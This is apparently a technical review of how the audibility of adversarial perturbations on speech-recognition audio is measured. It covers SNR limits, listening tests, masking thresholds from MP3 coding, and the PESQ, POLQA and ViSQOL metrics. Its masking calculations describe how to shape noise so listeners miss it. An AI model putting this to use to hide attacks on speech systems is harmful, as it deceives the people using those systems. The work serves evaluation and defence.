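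By the usual standard, these perturbations were small. The average peak-level difference for the spoken classes ranged from −40 dB for "up" to −48 dB for "left". The difference was below −32 dB for more than 90% of recordings in every spoken class except "up" (89.2%). In the "silence" class, which contains no speech, only 48% of recordings were below −32 dB because there was so little sound to compare the perturbation with.

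Vadillo and Santana then measured the vocal and background parts of each recording separately. They defined the vocal part as the continuous stretch that holds about 95% of the energy, and the background as everything before and after it. In the vocal part, both the peak-level and mean-level differences were well below −32 dB in almost every recording. In the background part, the peak-level difference still looked acceptable, but the mean-level difference was above −32 dB in a large majority of recordings and above −20 dB in about half.

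For the listening test, the researchers sorted recordings into three bands by average level: low (below 50 dB), medium (50 to 70 dB) and high (above 70 dB). On the scale they used, a 16-bit file can reach about 90 dB. Eighteen people took part, six for each band. Each person did six ABX trials, matching a third recording to either the clean or the perturbed version, for a total of 36 trials per band.

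| Level of the original recording | Correct ABX answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.2% | 85% to 99% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 78% to 98% |
| High | 55.6% | 38% to 72% |

Listeners could plainly hear the perturbation in quiet and medium recordings and were highly confident in more than 75% of their answers. For the loud recordings, they reported low confidence in 75% of answers.

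Before the ABX trials, each listener also heard 12 single clips, some clean and some perturbed. They named the command in each clip and rated how natural it sounded. A rating of 1 meant an obviously artificial noise, 4 meant that any noise probably came from the microphone or surroundings, and 5 meant no artificial perturbation. Listeners gave a 4 or 5 to 65.5% of the clean clips and 33% of the perturbed ones.

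Ratings of perturbed and clean clips differed most for quiet recordings, where 86.9% of perturbed clips got a 1 or 2, compared with 14.7% of clean ones. Among loud recordings, perturbed clips got a 4 or 5 at least as often as clean ones, and perhaps slightly more often. People could still recognize the words in most perturbed clips. They misidentified 4 of the 106 perturbed clips and 9 of the 110 clean ones.

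Vadillo and Santana conclude that the conventional measures do not reliably predict what people perceive, and they propose reporting the vocal and background parts separately. The case against the −32 dB threshold is strong, since most perturbations met it and listeners still heard them easily in two of the three bands. However, the 90% figures describe the whole validation set, while the listening test took an equal share of recordings from each band. If quiet recordings are rare in the full set, they were overrepresented in the test.

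The case against SNR itself is weaker. An attacker computes a universal perturbation without knowing which recording it will be added to, so its level is the same for quiet and loud speakers. Adding it to a recording that is 20 dB quieter lowers the SNR by 20 dB. Each recording's SNR would therefore tend to rank the three bands correctly, with the perturbation most audible in quiet recordings.

Thirty-six trials are also too few to support the paper's claim that listeners could not distinguish the perturbed versions of loud recordings from the clean ones. The true success rate could be as high as 72%. Even if it were close to the observed rate, listeners could still pick out the original about three times in four in a two-alternative forced choice, which is an easier task than ABX.

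With only six people per band, one unusually sharp or careless listener could shift a result noticeably. Different people heard different bands, so some of the difference between bands may come from the listeners or the clips. Each recording's level was also an average over the whole recording, background included, so some "loud" recordings may have had noisy backgrounds that helped to cover the perturbation.

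The study also doesn't show whether its results apply to other kinds of perturbation. Vadillo and Santana chose universal perturbations because their early experiments convinced them that ones fitted to individual recordings were "undoubtedly imperceptible", but this was their own impression rather than a result from the 18 listeners. One-second commands also differ from ordinary conversation, which has pauses throughout.

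### A steady hiss at 27 dB

*TransferBreaker* shows how the problem of pauses can arise from the limit itself. It turns a minimum SNR of 27 dB into a limit on every sample:

max |δᵢ| ≤ √(P(x) ÷ 10^(27/10))

P(x) is the average power of the whole recording. The average squared change can't exceed the largest squared change, so any perturbation within this limit has an SNR of at least 27 dB. For the ten-second recording above, P(x) is about 0.008, which gives a limit of 0.004 throughout, in the pauses as well as in the loudest syllable.

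The energy of the perturbations in *TransferBreaker* stayed nearly constant from frame to frame, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of only 0.05. The energy of speech varies far more, so when the speaker pauses, the noise continues with no speech to mask it.

The paper reports computed scores of 3.0 on PESQ, which estimates speech quality on a scale from about −0.5 to 4.5, and 0.97 out of 1 on short-time objective intelligibility (STOI).

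STOI estimates whether people can make out the words. Taal, Hendriks and colleagues (2011), in *An Algorithm for Intelligibility Prediction of Time–Frequency Weighted Noisy Speech*, designed it to compare how the clean and altered recordings rise and fall in level:

1. Cut both recordings into frames of about 26 milliseconds, and discard every frame where the clean speech is more than 40 dB below its loudest frame.
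2. Split the sound into 15 frequency bands, centred between 150 Hz and about 4,300 Hz, and track the level in each band over time.
3. In each band, take overlapping stretches of 384 milliseconds and calculate the correlation between the clean and altered levels. Before this, rescale the altered levels to match the clean ones and limit how much any single moment of severe damage can count.
4. Average all the correlations.

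A score near 1 means that the two recordings rise and fall together, which is a good sign that the words are still clear, but it isn't a percentage of words understood. STOI discards silent frames because they contribute nothing to intelligibility, so it is bad at detecting noise in pauses. In the ten-second example, the background is already 40 dB below the average level of the speech and even further below the loudest frame, so STOI would discard the pauses before measuring anything. It would also miss a whistle at 6,000 Hz, which is above its highest band.

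The high STOI score in *TransferBreaker* is therefore compatible with an obvious hiss. The paper attributes the lower PESQ score mainly to noise in the pauses between words. This explanation is plausible, and one could check it by removing the hiss from the pauses and running PESQ again. The paper has no listening test, so it is harder to say how loud the hiss would seem to people. That would depend on the background sound already in each recording and the playback volume.

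### When a large difference sounds natural

SNR can also make a change look far worse than it sounds. A pure tone at 500 Hz repeats every two milliseconds, so a delay of one millisecond turns each peak into a trough. The difference between the two tones then has four times the power of the original, which is an SNR of −6 dB, even though the tones sound the same. Similarly, a recording sped up by 1% is 30 milliseconds ahead of the original after three seconds, so a sample-by-sample comparison no longer lines up the same sounds.

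This may help explain why SNR predicted perceived similarity very poorly in a large study of music. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers judge how similar altered clips sounded to the originals, using 18,000 pairs. They correlated the volunteers' ranking of the clips with the ranking by SNR, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The correlation was 0.18 when volunteers rated the clips and 0.26 when they chose which of two altered versions was closer to the original.

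The alterations included three kinds of added noise, as well as changes in pitch, speed and dynamic range. Liu and colleagues chose them to imitate common attacks and did not compute them to fool a particular model. The low correlations are good evidence that SNR can't rank such different alterations against each other. They are weaker evidence about whether it can rank two steady hisses added to the same speech.

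Reverberation is the clearest case of a large difference that can sound natural. When someone talks in a room, the microphone picks up the direct sound and then many weaker copies that have bounced off the walls. Chen and colleagues disguised their changes as this kind of echo instead of adding noise. The perturbation δ is still x' − x, but it consists mostly of delayed copies of the speech.

The perturbed recordings scored very badly when compared with the original, "dry" speech. The SNR was below −4 dB, so the difference between the two had more than two and a half times the energy of the speech, and PESQ scores were below 1.90. Chen and colleagues then changed only the reference, comparing the same recordings with speech to which they had added ordinary room echo. Average SNRs now ranged from 18.7 to 30.3 dB across three kinds of speech system, and PESQ scores from 3.11 to 3.82.

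Thirty volunteers also listened to the recordings over a loudspeaker and through earphones. They scored each one from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to be a noisy adversarial example instead of clean speech. The paper summarises their answers with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cutoff score where listeners mistake perturbed recordings for clean ones as often as they mistake clean ones for perturbed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 0.

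The artificial echoes had a rate of 0.37 in the results, although the introduction gives 0.33. If the scores follow bell curves, 0.37 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7. Perturbations limited by the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm had rates of only 0.07 and 0.06, or a d′ of about 3, so people spotted them easily. Perturbations that relied on masking had a rate of 0.28, even though their SNR was not the best of the three additive kinds.

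These rates don't all measure the same thing. The unperturbed recordings were dry originals in the tests of additive perturbations, but had ordinary echo in the tests of artificial echoes. The 0.37 is therefore evidence that people often mistake the artificial echo for the sound of a room. It doesn't show that they would miss the change if they could compare it with the dry original. A podcaster who had recorded in a padded studio, for example, would have good reason to wonder where the echo came from.

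## Why does noise of the same energy sound louder at some frequencies?

A rumble, a whistle and a hiss can all have the same SNR without sounding equally loud. One reason is that people hear some frequencies better than others, even in silence. The other is that speech covers noise best at the frequencies where the speech is strong. Engineers have studied both effects closely to compress music. An MP3 encoder saves space by storing sound less precisely. This adds noise, which the encoder has to put where people won't hear it.

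### Hearing in silence

Sound pressure level (SPL) measures the strength of a sound in the air, in decibels relative to a pressure of 20 micropascals. The threshold in quiet is the lowest level at which an average listener can detect a pure tone when there is no other sound. Painter and Spanias, in *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*, use a standard approximation for a young listener with acute hearing:

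T(f) = 3.64 · f^(−0.8) − 6.5 · e^(−0.6 · (f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 · f⁴

Here f is the frequency in thousands of hertz. The hearing threshold is about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz, −5 dB at 3,300 Hz and 5 dB at 8,000 Hz. A negative level means the sound's pressure is below the reference pressure. The dip near 3,300 Hz comes largely from the outer ear and ear canal, which resonate and raise the level at the eardrum by up to 15 dB.

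Equal-loudness contours extend the comparison to sounds above the threshold. Each contour joins tones that people judge equally loud. ISO's *Acoustics* (2023) contains the international standard for these contours, ISO 226. To sound as loud as a 1,000 Hz tone at 40 dB, a tone needs about 64 dB at 100 Hz, 36 dB at 3,150 Hz and 52 dB at 8,000 Hz. The 8,000 Hz tone therefore needs about 40 times the power of the 3,150 Hz tone to sound equally loud. Hearing is most sensitive between roughly 2,000 and 5,000 Hz.

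Suzuki, Takeshima and Kurakata (2024) report in *Revision of ISO 226 "Normal Equal-Loudness-Level Contours" from 2003 to 2023 edition* that the current contours differ from the 2003 edition by at most 0.6 dB, so results based on the older edition still hold. Both editions cover only pure tones. ISO (2003) explained that there was too little data on bands of noise, but said the contours could apply to bands a third of an octave wide. Many perturbations cover a much wider range of frequencies, and the loudness of wide noise also depends on how the ear divides up the spectrum.

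### Critical bands

Each frequency moves a coiled membrane in the inner ear most at one place. The ear therefore works like a row of overlapping filters, each responding to a limited range of frequencies called a critical band. Painter and Spanias give the width of a band as about 100 Hz for frequencies up to 500 Hz, and about 20% of the centre frequency above that.

The Bark scale measures frequency in critical bands, each one Bark wide. The range from 0 to 8,000 Hz covers about 21 Barks, and 1,000 to 4,000 Hz covers about nine.

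White noise has the same power in every hertz, so it puts more power into the wide bands at high frequencies. *Transform Coding of Audio Signals Using Perceptual Noise Criteria* (Johnston, 1988) lists a band 160 Hz wide around 1,000 Hz and one 1,300 Hz wide around 7,000 Hz. The higher band gets about eight times as much of the noise's power, or 9 dB more.

Critical bands also affect loudness directly. If an experimenter widens a band of noise while keeping its total power constant, it sounds equally loud until it is wider than one critical band. Beyond that width, the noise sounds louder.

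Moving all the energy of white noise into the range from 1,000 to 4,000 Hz has two opposing effects on its loudness in a silent room. More of the energy falls where hearing is most sensitive, which makes the noise louder, but the noise covers nine critical bands instead of 21, which makes it quieter. The equal-loudness contours can't show which effect is larger because they describe one tone at a time.

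### How speech covers noise

Speech can mask noise because a strong sound moves its part of the membrane so much that a weaker sound at the same place makes no noticeable difference. *The perceptual basis for audio compression* (Kohlrausch, 2007) illustrates this with the vowel in "father". Removing one of the vowel's strong tones clearly changes the modelled response of the inner ear, but removing a weak one does not change it noticeably. Added noise is likewise inaudible if it leaves the response almost unchanged.

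How far below the speech the noise must be depends on what kind of sound is masking it. In one experiment that Painter and Spanias describe, a narrow band of noise at 80 dB could hide a tone of up to 76 dB, a gap of 4 dB. In another, a tone at 80 dB could hide a narrow band of noise only up to 56 dB, a gap of 24 dB.

Speech contains both tones and noise. A vowel consists mostly of separate tones because the vocal folds vibrate at a regular rate, while the rushing air of an "s" closely resembles noise. In a talk reported by the Audio Engineering Society (AES, 2022), James Johnston, one of the engineers behind MP3, suggested a gap of about 15 dB as an approximation for speech.

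The evidence is less clear when noise hides other noise, as an "s" would hide a hissy perturbation. Brandenburg, Faller and colleagues, in *Perceptual Coding of High-Quality Digital Audio*, say that current models use a gap of about 6 dB. Painter and Spanias cite a study of broadband noise that implies nearly 26 dB, and they warn that the result depends on how the two waveforms line up.

Masking also extends beyond the masker's own critical band, and further towards higher frequencies than lower ones. In a common approximation, it weakens by about 10 dB per Bark going up and 25 dB per Bark going down. The strong low tones of a vowel can therefore help mask noise at somewhat higher frequencies, but an "s" does little to mask noise at lower frequencies.

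One of the rules in Johnston's talk was that people will hear the noise if it is exposed in any critical band, even if it is well masked in most bands.

Masking continues briefly after the masker stops. Painter and Spanias say this postmasking lasts 50 to 300 milliseconds, depending on the masker's strength and duration. Brandenburg and colleagues say it stays strong for at least about 10 milliseconds after a loud sound and has some effect for 100 to 200. Masking also starts slightly before the masker does, but this premasking lasts a few milliseconds at most. Speech therefore masks a steady hiss in a two-second pause between sentences for only a fraction of a second at the start of the pause, and hardly at all before the next word.

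### Calculating a masking threshold

A masking threshold combines these effects into one curve that estimates how much noise can go unheard at each frequency. A well-known method is psychoacoustic model 1 from MPEG-1, the 1990s standard that introduced MP3. Painter and Spanias set it out in five steps:

1. **Spectrum.** Take a frame of 512 samples and calculate its power at 256 frequencies. Convert the results to dB SPL by assuming that the loudest tone the file can hold will play at about 90 dB. With 16,000 samples a second, each frame lasts 32 milliseconds.
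2. **Maskers.** Treat a peak as a tone if it is at least 7 dB stronger than the frequencies around it. In each critical band, add up the remaining power and treat it as a single noise masker.
3. **Thinning out.** Discard any masker below the threshold in quiet. If two maskers are within half a Bark of each other, keep only the stronger.
4. **Spreading.** Calculate how much noise each masker can hide at its own frequency and at the frequencies around it.
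5. **Addition.** At each frequency, convert the contributions of all the maskers and the threshold in quiet from decibels to power, add them, and convert the sum back to decibels.

The fourth step uses one formula for tones and another for noise:

T(tone) = P − 6.025 − 0.275z + S

T(noise) = P − 2.025 − 0.175z + S

P is the masker's level in decibels and z is its position in Barks. S is the spreading function, which is zero at the masker and falls on either side. Its slopes depend on the masker's level, because the ear separates frequencies less sharply when sounds are loud.

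Take a tone at 1,000 Hz, or 8.5 Barks, with a level of 70 dB:

| Frequency | Distance from the tone | S | Threshold from the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 Hz | 2 Barks below | −51 dB | 11 dB |
| 850 Hz | 1 Bark below | −34 dB | 28 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 0 | 0 dB | 62 dB |
| 1,170 Hz | 1 Bark above | −17 dB | 45 dB |
| 1,350 Hz | 2 Barks above | −23.5 dB | 38 dB |

Adding the threshold in quiet raises the figure at 720 Hz to 12 dB and hardly changes the others. If the masker were a 70 dB band of noise instead of a tone, the threshold at 1,000 Hz would be about 66 dB.

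The noise-to-mask ratio (NMR) compares the noise in a critical band with the threshold there:

NMR = noise level − masking threshold

The noise-to-mask ratio (NMR) is the noise level minus the masking threshold, both in decibels. According to the model, people should hear the noise if the NMR is positive but not if it is negative. Engineers use the lowest threshold within the band to be cautious, but this rough example uses the threshold at the centre. Noise at 40 dB in the band around 1,000 Hz has an NMR of −22 dB. Moving the same noise to the band around 720 Hz raises the NMR to +28 dB, although the SNR is still 30 dB.

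### The same noise under a vowel and an "s"

White noise in a file with 16,000 samples a second fills the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz. Suppose someone squeezes the same energy into the range from 1,000 to 4,000 Hz, which researchers have also tried for an adversarial perturbation. The noise now occupies three-eighths of its former width, so its power per hertz rises by

10 · log₁₀(8/3) ≈ 4.3 dB

and drops to zero everywhere else. The SNR doesn't change.

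Which version is easier to hear depends on the speech. For example, if the vowel in "sat" is at 66 dB SPL and the noise is at 39 dB, the SNR during the vowel is 27 dB. The speech levels in the table are plausible values chosen for illustration. The thresholds come from the formulas of model 1, with the vowel treated as tones and the "s" as noise. They leave out spreading between bands, which adds little here.

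| Critical band around | White noise | Squeezed noise | Level of "a" | Threshold under "a" | Level of "s" | Threshold under "s" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Hz | 22 dB | 26 dB | 56 dB | 48 dB | 22 dB | 19 dB |
| 2,500 Hz | 26 dB | 30 dB | 46 dB | 36 dB | 28 dB | 23 dB |
| 3,400 Hz | 27 dB | 32 dB | 44 dB | 33 dB | 36 dB | 31 dB |
| 7,000 Hz | 31 dB | none | 22 dB | 11 dB | 52 dB | 46 dB |

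During the vowel, the squeezed noise is below the threshold in every band. The white noise is even further below it up to 3,400 Hz, but at 7,000 Hz it is 20 dB above the threshold, because the vowel has almost no energy there. A listener would hear the white noise as a thin, high hiss, so squeezing the noise is an improvement.

During the "s", the white noise is harder to hear than the squeezed noise. The white noise is 15 dB below the threshold around 7,000 Hz and only about 3 dB above it in the bands at 1,000 and 2,500 Hz. The squeezed noise is about 7 dB above the threshold in those two bands, because most of its energy lies at frequencies where the "s" is weak.

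The "s" would hide noise confined to the range from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz even better. The power per hertz of this noise would be 3 dB higher than that of white noise, so its level in the band around 7,000 Hz would be 34 dB. That is 12 dB below the masking threshold during the "s" but 23 dB above the threshold during the vowel. None of these three ranges hides the noise throughout the word, so the noise has to shift in frequency as the speech changes to stay hidden.

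Averaged over a long recording, the spectrum of speech is more like the vowel's. It falls rapidly above 4,000 to 5,000 Hz (Herre, Quackenbush and colleagues, *Perceptual Audio Coding*, 2025), so speech does little to mask the upper half of white noise's frequency range much of the time.

Model 1 may overestimate how much noise the vowel masks. With Johnston's gap of 15 dB for speech, the threshold at 3,400 Hz would be 29 dB, and the squeezed noise would be 3 dB above it. People might then hear the noise faintly, but it would still exceed the threshold by much less than the white noise does at 7,000 Hz.

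### The 13 dB demonstration

Johnston made a well-known demonstration of how much the placement of noise matters. *13dB Miracle* (Slaney, 2025) credits it to him and Karlheinz Brandenburg, another of the engineers behind MP3. The demonstration uses one piece of music with two kinds of added noise, each at an SNR of 13.6 dB, so the noise has about 1/23 of the music's energy.

AES's *A Personal History of Perceptual Audio Coding* describes a meeting at which Johnston played a recording of male voices singing with added noise. The recording was "very noisy" with white noise but "not bad sounding" with noise shaped to fit under the masking threshold. Johnston also played the shaped noise by itself. It was easy to hear and sounded somewhat like a badly distorted copy of the singing, but the music had covered it.

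The journalist Robert Harley heard the demonstration at an AES convention in October 1993. *Robert Harley on Noise/Mask Ratios* calls the shaped noise "virtually inaudible" and the version with white noise "grossly distorted". The presenters then ran both through a device that displayed the noise-to-mask ratio (NMR) in 27 critical bands. The white noise was well above the masking threshold, and the shaped noise was below it.

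This is convincing evidence that SNR alone can't predict what people hear. It is weaker evidence that the shaped noise was completely inaudible, since "not bad sounding" suggests that some people noticed a change, and neither account describes a controlled listening test. Harley also says the white noise had a static level, while the AES report calls it "sample modulated", which suggests it followed the level of the music. If the level was static, some of the difference came from quiet moments in the music and not from the choice of frequencies.

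Johnston's 1988 paper has more rigorous evidence. He used a masking threshold to shape the noise in a music compressor, and listeners in a formal test could not tell the compressed recordings from the originals. He noted that the SNR of such recordings "may be remarkably low". Brandenburg's compressor also sounded very good but had a poor SNR, and he proposed the NMR as a better measure.

Speech engineers had found a milder version of the same effect. According to Herre and colleagues, early speech coders maximized the SNR, which left noise with a flat spectrum. Later coders made the noise roughly follow the spectrum of the speech, which sounded better despite a lower SNR. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) applied MP3's thresholds to adversarial perturbations.

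### How reliable the thresholds are

Masking models differ in how much noise they treat as hidden by a tone. For a tone at 1,000 Hz, model 1 sets the masking threshold about 8 dB below the tone. Johnston's 1988 formula sets it 23.5 dB below, close to the 24 dB in the experiment with the 80 dB tone, and Brandenburg and colleagues give about 30 dB for current models. Noise just under model 1's threshold could therefore be 15 to 22 dB above the other thresholds. Readers can't tell much from a claim that a perturbation is "below the masking threshold" unless they know which model was used.

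Johnston's 1988 method tries to account for sounds that are neither pure tones nor pure noise. It measures how flat the spectrum is and uses the result to choose a gap between 5.5 dB, the figure for noise, and the larger figure for tones. Speech with frequencies from 200 to 3,200 Hz measured between a third and half of the way from noise to a pure tone. At 3,400 Hz, that would give a gap of about 14 to 18.5 dB, which fits the 15 dB he later suggested for speech.

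The models also need an assumed playback level. At Model 1's assumed level, the steady hiss from the earlier ten-second example, with an RMS amplitude of 0.004, is at about 45 dB SPL. If a listener turns the volume up by 20 dB, the speech and the hiss rise together, so the masking changes fairly little. But noise that was inaudible only because it was below the threshold in quiet may now be well above it. Brandenburg and colleagues say that listeners can invalidate any calculation based on absolute levels by changing the volume, so commercial encoders usually just set a very low minimum threshold.

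The thresholds are averages for people aged 18 to 25 with normal hearing, the group on which ISO bases its contours. Even among people with normal hearing, a person's threshold at a given frequency can be 20 dB above or below the average. A hiss that a model rates as inaudible may therefore be audible to someone with unusually good hearing.

Models based on power also leave out much of what happens within each frame. *Noise power fluctuations and the masking of sine signals* compared two narrow bands of noise with equal power, one with the usual random fluctuations and one almost steady. The steady noise was about 5 dB worse at hiding a tone, but a model that considers only power would predict the same masking for both.

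Johnston also said in his 2022 talk that a difference in timing between two sounds may prevent one from masking the other. A deep voice produces around 100 pulses a second, and the sound is weaker between them. Kohlrausch notes that people can hear gaps of only 2 or 3 milliseconds in continuous noise. A listener might therefore hear a steady hiss between the pulses, even if the vowel's average level seems high enough to cover it.

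Sudden sounds cause a bigger error. Suppose a 32-millisecond frame begins in silence and ends with the burst of a "t". The burst raises the model's threshold for the whole frame, so the model allows noise throughout it. But premasking hides noise only in the last few milliseconds before the burst, so people may hear the earlier noise, which audio engineers call a pre-echo.

Shorter frames reduce this problem but separate frequencies less finely. They are also much shorter than the several hundred milliseconds over which people combine information to detect weak sounds. Kohlrausch describes the usual frame of 20 to 30 milliseconds as a pragmatic compromise, with special treatment for sounds that start abruptly, such as drumbeats.

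## How do PESQ, POLQA and ViSQOL turn two recordings into a score?

PESQ, POLQA and ViSQOL rate a whole recording, whereas a masking model estimates whether people can hear noise at a particular moment and frequency. Each program uses a simplified model of hearing to compare the original recording with the changed one, then calculates a single score that resembles a mean opinion score. They are called full-reference metrics because they need the original.

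Phone and internet companies use these programs to check connections and codecs (which compress speech for transmission) without recruiting listeners. Researchers who study adversarial perturbations have adopted them for the same reason. Although the programs compare the changed recording with the original, the ratings they predict come mostly from tests like those in P.800, where people hear only the changed recording. A high score therefore predicts that people won't mind the perturbation, though they may still be able to detect it.

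### How PESQ calculates a score

PESQ stands for Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality. The ITU standardised it in 2001, as P.862, for narrowband telephone networks. The calculation has eight steps:

1. **Level.** Scale both recordings to the same speech level, equivalent to about 79 dB SPL at the listener's ear.
2. **Handset.** Filter both recordings to imitate a telephone handset.
3. **Timing.** Estimate the delay between the recordings for each stretch of speech, and line up the matching parts.
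4. **Spectrum.** Cut both recordings into 32-millisecond frames that overlap by half. Calculate the power in 42 bands on the Bark scale, or 49 if there are 16,000 samples a second.
5. **Compensation.** Partly cancel any constant difference in tone and any slow change in volume, since listeners mind these less than noise.
6. **Loudness.** Convert the power in each cell (one band in one frame) into an estimate of how loud it sounds.
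7. **Disturbance.** Subtract the original's loudness from that of the changed recording, ignoring small differences.
8. **Pooling.** Combine the differences into two totals and subtract both from 4.5.

The loudness formula in step 6 is

L = k · [(0.5 + 0.5 · P ÷ P₀)^0.23 − 1]

P is the power in the cell, P₀ is the power of a sound at the threshold in quiet, and k is a constant for the band. A sound at the threshold has a loudness of zero. The exponent is slightly larger in the lowest bands. Multiplying the power of a strong sound by ten makes it only about 1.7 times as loud.

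Step 7 uses a "dead zone" as a rough substitute for masking. In each cell, PESQ multiplies the smaller of the two loudness values by 0.25. If the difference between the recordings is below this amount, PESQ counts it as zero; otherwise, it subtracts the amount from the difference.

Here is the calculation for three cells, leaving out the compensation in step 5 and giving loudness in units of k:

| Cell | Original | With noise | Dead zone | Disturbance |
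|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech 40 dB above the threshold, noise equally strong | 6.09 | 7.32 | 1.52 | 0 |
| The same speech, noise 6 dB stronger than the speech | 6.09 | 9.27 | 1.52 | 1.65 |
| Silent pause, noise 20 dB above the threshold | 0 | 1.46 | 0 | 1.46 |

The noise in the pause is 20 dB weaker than that in the first row, but only the noise in the pause lowers the PESQ score. PESQ is therefore sensitive to hiss between sentences, which barely affects SNR and which STOI discards.

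During speech, the dead zone allows much more noise than a masking threshold does. Noise that stays 10 dB below the speech in every cell would barely lower the PESQ score, even though it fluctuates. Johnston suggested a gap of 15 dB for speech, so people might well hear this noise. A recording can therefore get close to the top PESQ score while its perturbation is above the masking threshold.

PESQ calculates a second disturbance that counts only added sound. If a codec drops part of a vowel, what remains still sounds like one voice, but listeners tend to hear an added sound as separate from the speech and find it more annoying. For each cell, PESQ multiplies the first disturbance by

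((P of the changed recording + 50) ÷ (P of the original + 50))^1.2

The constant 50 stops nearly silent cells from producing huge ratios. PESQ replaces any result of this formula below 3 with zero and caps results at 12. A cell counts only if the change raises its power to at least about 2.5 times the original, and it gets the full weight at about 8 times. This matters for adversarial perturbations because most of them add sound.

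### Pooling the disturbances

PESQ first combines the bands within each frame. It gives slightly more weight to frames where the original is quiet, up to about 20% more for silence. It then combines the frames in two stages, both of which emphasise the worst moments.

In the first stage, PESQ takes groups of 20 frames, or about a third of a second. It raises each frame's disturbance to the sixth power, averages the results and takes the sixth root. If one frame has a disturbance of 10 and the other 19 have none, the group's value is 6.1, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. In the second stage, PESQ takes the root mean square of the group values. A steady disturbance that fills two seconds out of ten therefore contributes 45% of what it would if it lasted throughout, whereas with an ordinary average it would contribute 20%.

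The raw score is

PESQ = 4.5 − 0.1 · D − 0.0309 · A

D is the total of the first, "symmetric" disturbance, and A is the total for added sound. If D is 8 and A is 15, the score is 4.5 − 0.80 − 0.46 = 3.24. Two identical recordings score 4.5, and the worst possible score is about −0.5.

These calculations support the explanation in *TransferBreaker* that noise in the pauses lowered its PESQ score, since neither the dead zone nor the pooling much reduces the penalty for a steady hiss in a pause.

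### Several scores called PESQ

Raw scores don't match the scale from 1 to 5 that listeners use. ITU (2003) therefore added P.862.1, which converts them with an S-shaped curve fitted to a large collection of listening tests in different languages:

MOS = 0.999 + 4 ÷ (1 + e^(4.6607 − 1.4945 · raw))

The narrowband filter remained a problem for better equipment. It imitates a handset that strongly weakens sound below 300 Hz and above 3,100 Hz. The wideband version, P.862.2, assumes that people listen on wideband headphones and covers 50 to 7,000 Hz, according to ITU (2007). It has its own curve:

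MOS = 0.999 + 4 ÷ (1 + e^(3.8224 − 1.3669 · raw))

| Raw score | Narrowband MOS | Wideband MOS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 4.15 | 4.35 |
| 4.5 | 4.55 | 4.64 |

The table can't convert a narrowband result into a wideband one, because the same recording also gets a different raw score with each filter. For example, a whistle at 5,000 Hz barely affects the narrowband score but can lower the wideband score considerably.

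In *Navigating PESQ*, Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets (2025) found that raw narrowband and wideband scores differed by as much as 1.86 points on a collection of processed speech and other audio. Scores differed less between software packages that calculated the same version. One popular Python package almost exactly matched the ITU's own program. Another, which researchers use to train neural networks, was usually close but differed by up to 0.53. Some packages offer only the raw narrowband score, so a researcher may report it without realising that there are others.

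The wideband version of PESQ also contained an error for more than a decade. ITU (2018) found that it predicted scores 0.8 points too low on average because it passed the sound to the loudness model at the wrong level. The correction multiplies the signal by 0.251, which lowers it by 12 dB. Without it, PESQ treats a recording as 12 dB louder than it is, so a hiss slightly below the threshold of hearing in quiet can count as audible.

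Most researchers still use the uncorrected version. Torcoli and colleagues found no public program that included the correction, so they released one. On their recordings, the correction raised scores by 0.38 on average and 1.30 at most. The corrected and uncorrected scores correlated at 0.97, so two perturbations compared within one paper would usually rank the same with either version. But the same recording can pass a fixed cutoff, such as a PESQ of at least 3, with one version and fail it with the other. Researchers therefore need to report which version and software they used.

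### What POLQA changes

The ITU replaced PESQ (*Recommendation P.862*) with POLQA (Perceptual Objective Listening Quality Analysis), or P.863, in 2011. It deleted every version of PESQ on 5 January 2024 and refers readers to POLQA in its notice for P.862.

POLQA works in much the same way but covers a wider range of frequencies, from 50 to 14,000 Hz in its "superwideband" mode. It also handles internet calls better, in which software may stretch or squeeze the speech slightly to make up for late data packets. PESQ can count these small timing changes as damage.

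Another change is that POLQA is meant to build an idealised version of the original recording that emphasises what matters most to listeners, according to Hines, Skoglund and colleagues (2015) in *ViSQOL*. This suits P.800 tests, in which people compare what they hear with their own idea of good speech, but it doesn't make POLQA better suited to testing whether someone who has the original could find a difference.

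POLQA is the more natural choice for a wideband recording, but researchers seldom use it. Torcoli and colleagues counted more than 4,600 search results for PESQ in 2024 and just over 100 for POLQA. PESQ programs are free and easy to find, while POLQA requires a commercial licence.

POLQA also needs at least three seconds of active speech. The ITU recommends at least 3.2 seconds for PESQ, but the usual programs still score shorter recordings. Many tests of adversarial perturbations use one-second commands such as "yes" and "stop", so their PESQ scores come from recordings shorter than the standard covers.

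### How ViSQOL compares two spectrograms

ViSQOL (Virtual Speech Quality Objective Listener) is a free alternative. It measures how similar two spectrograms look instead of adding up differences in loudness. Hines and colleagues designed it mainly for internet calls, and engineers at Google later rewrote it. Chinen, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *ViSQOL v3*, describe the current design:

1. Split both recordings into frequency bands with gammatone filters, which imitate how places along the inner ear respond to sound. The bands get wider at high frequencies, much like critical bands. Measure the level in each band in 80-millisecond windows that start every 20 milliseconds.
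2. Cut the original's spectrogram into patches about half a second long.
3. Find the part of the changed recording that best matches each patch, then line up the two at the level of individual samples.
4. Calculate the similarity of each pair of patches.
5. Average the similarities and convert them to a score from 1 to 5.

The similarity measure is called the Neurogram Similarity Index Measure (NSIM). Researchers adapted it from SSIM, which estimates how much compression degrades an image, and first used it on neurograms to predict whether people would understand speech. A neurogram is a picture of simulated activity in the auditory nerve. ViSQOL applies NSIM directly to spectrograms, which takes far less computing than simulating the nerve.

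NSIM moves a small window, three bands by three frames, across the patch. At each position it calculates

NSIM = [(2 · μr · μd + C₁) ÷ (μr² + μd² + C₁)] × [(σrd + C₂) ÷ (σr · σd + C₂)]

The letters r and d stand for the reference (original) and degraded recordings. μ is the average level in the window, σ is the standard deviation and σrd is the covariance, which shows whether the levels in the two recordings rise and fall together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero.

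The first bracket compares the average levels. The second compares the patterns and is almost the same as a correlation. Both equal 1 for identical recordings.

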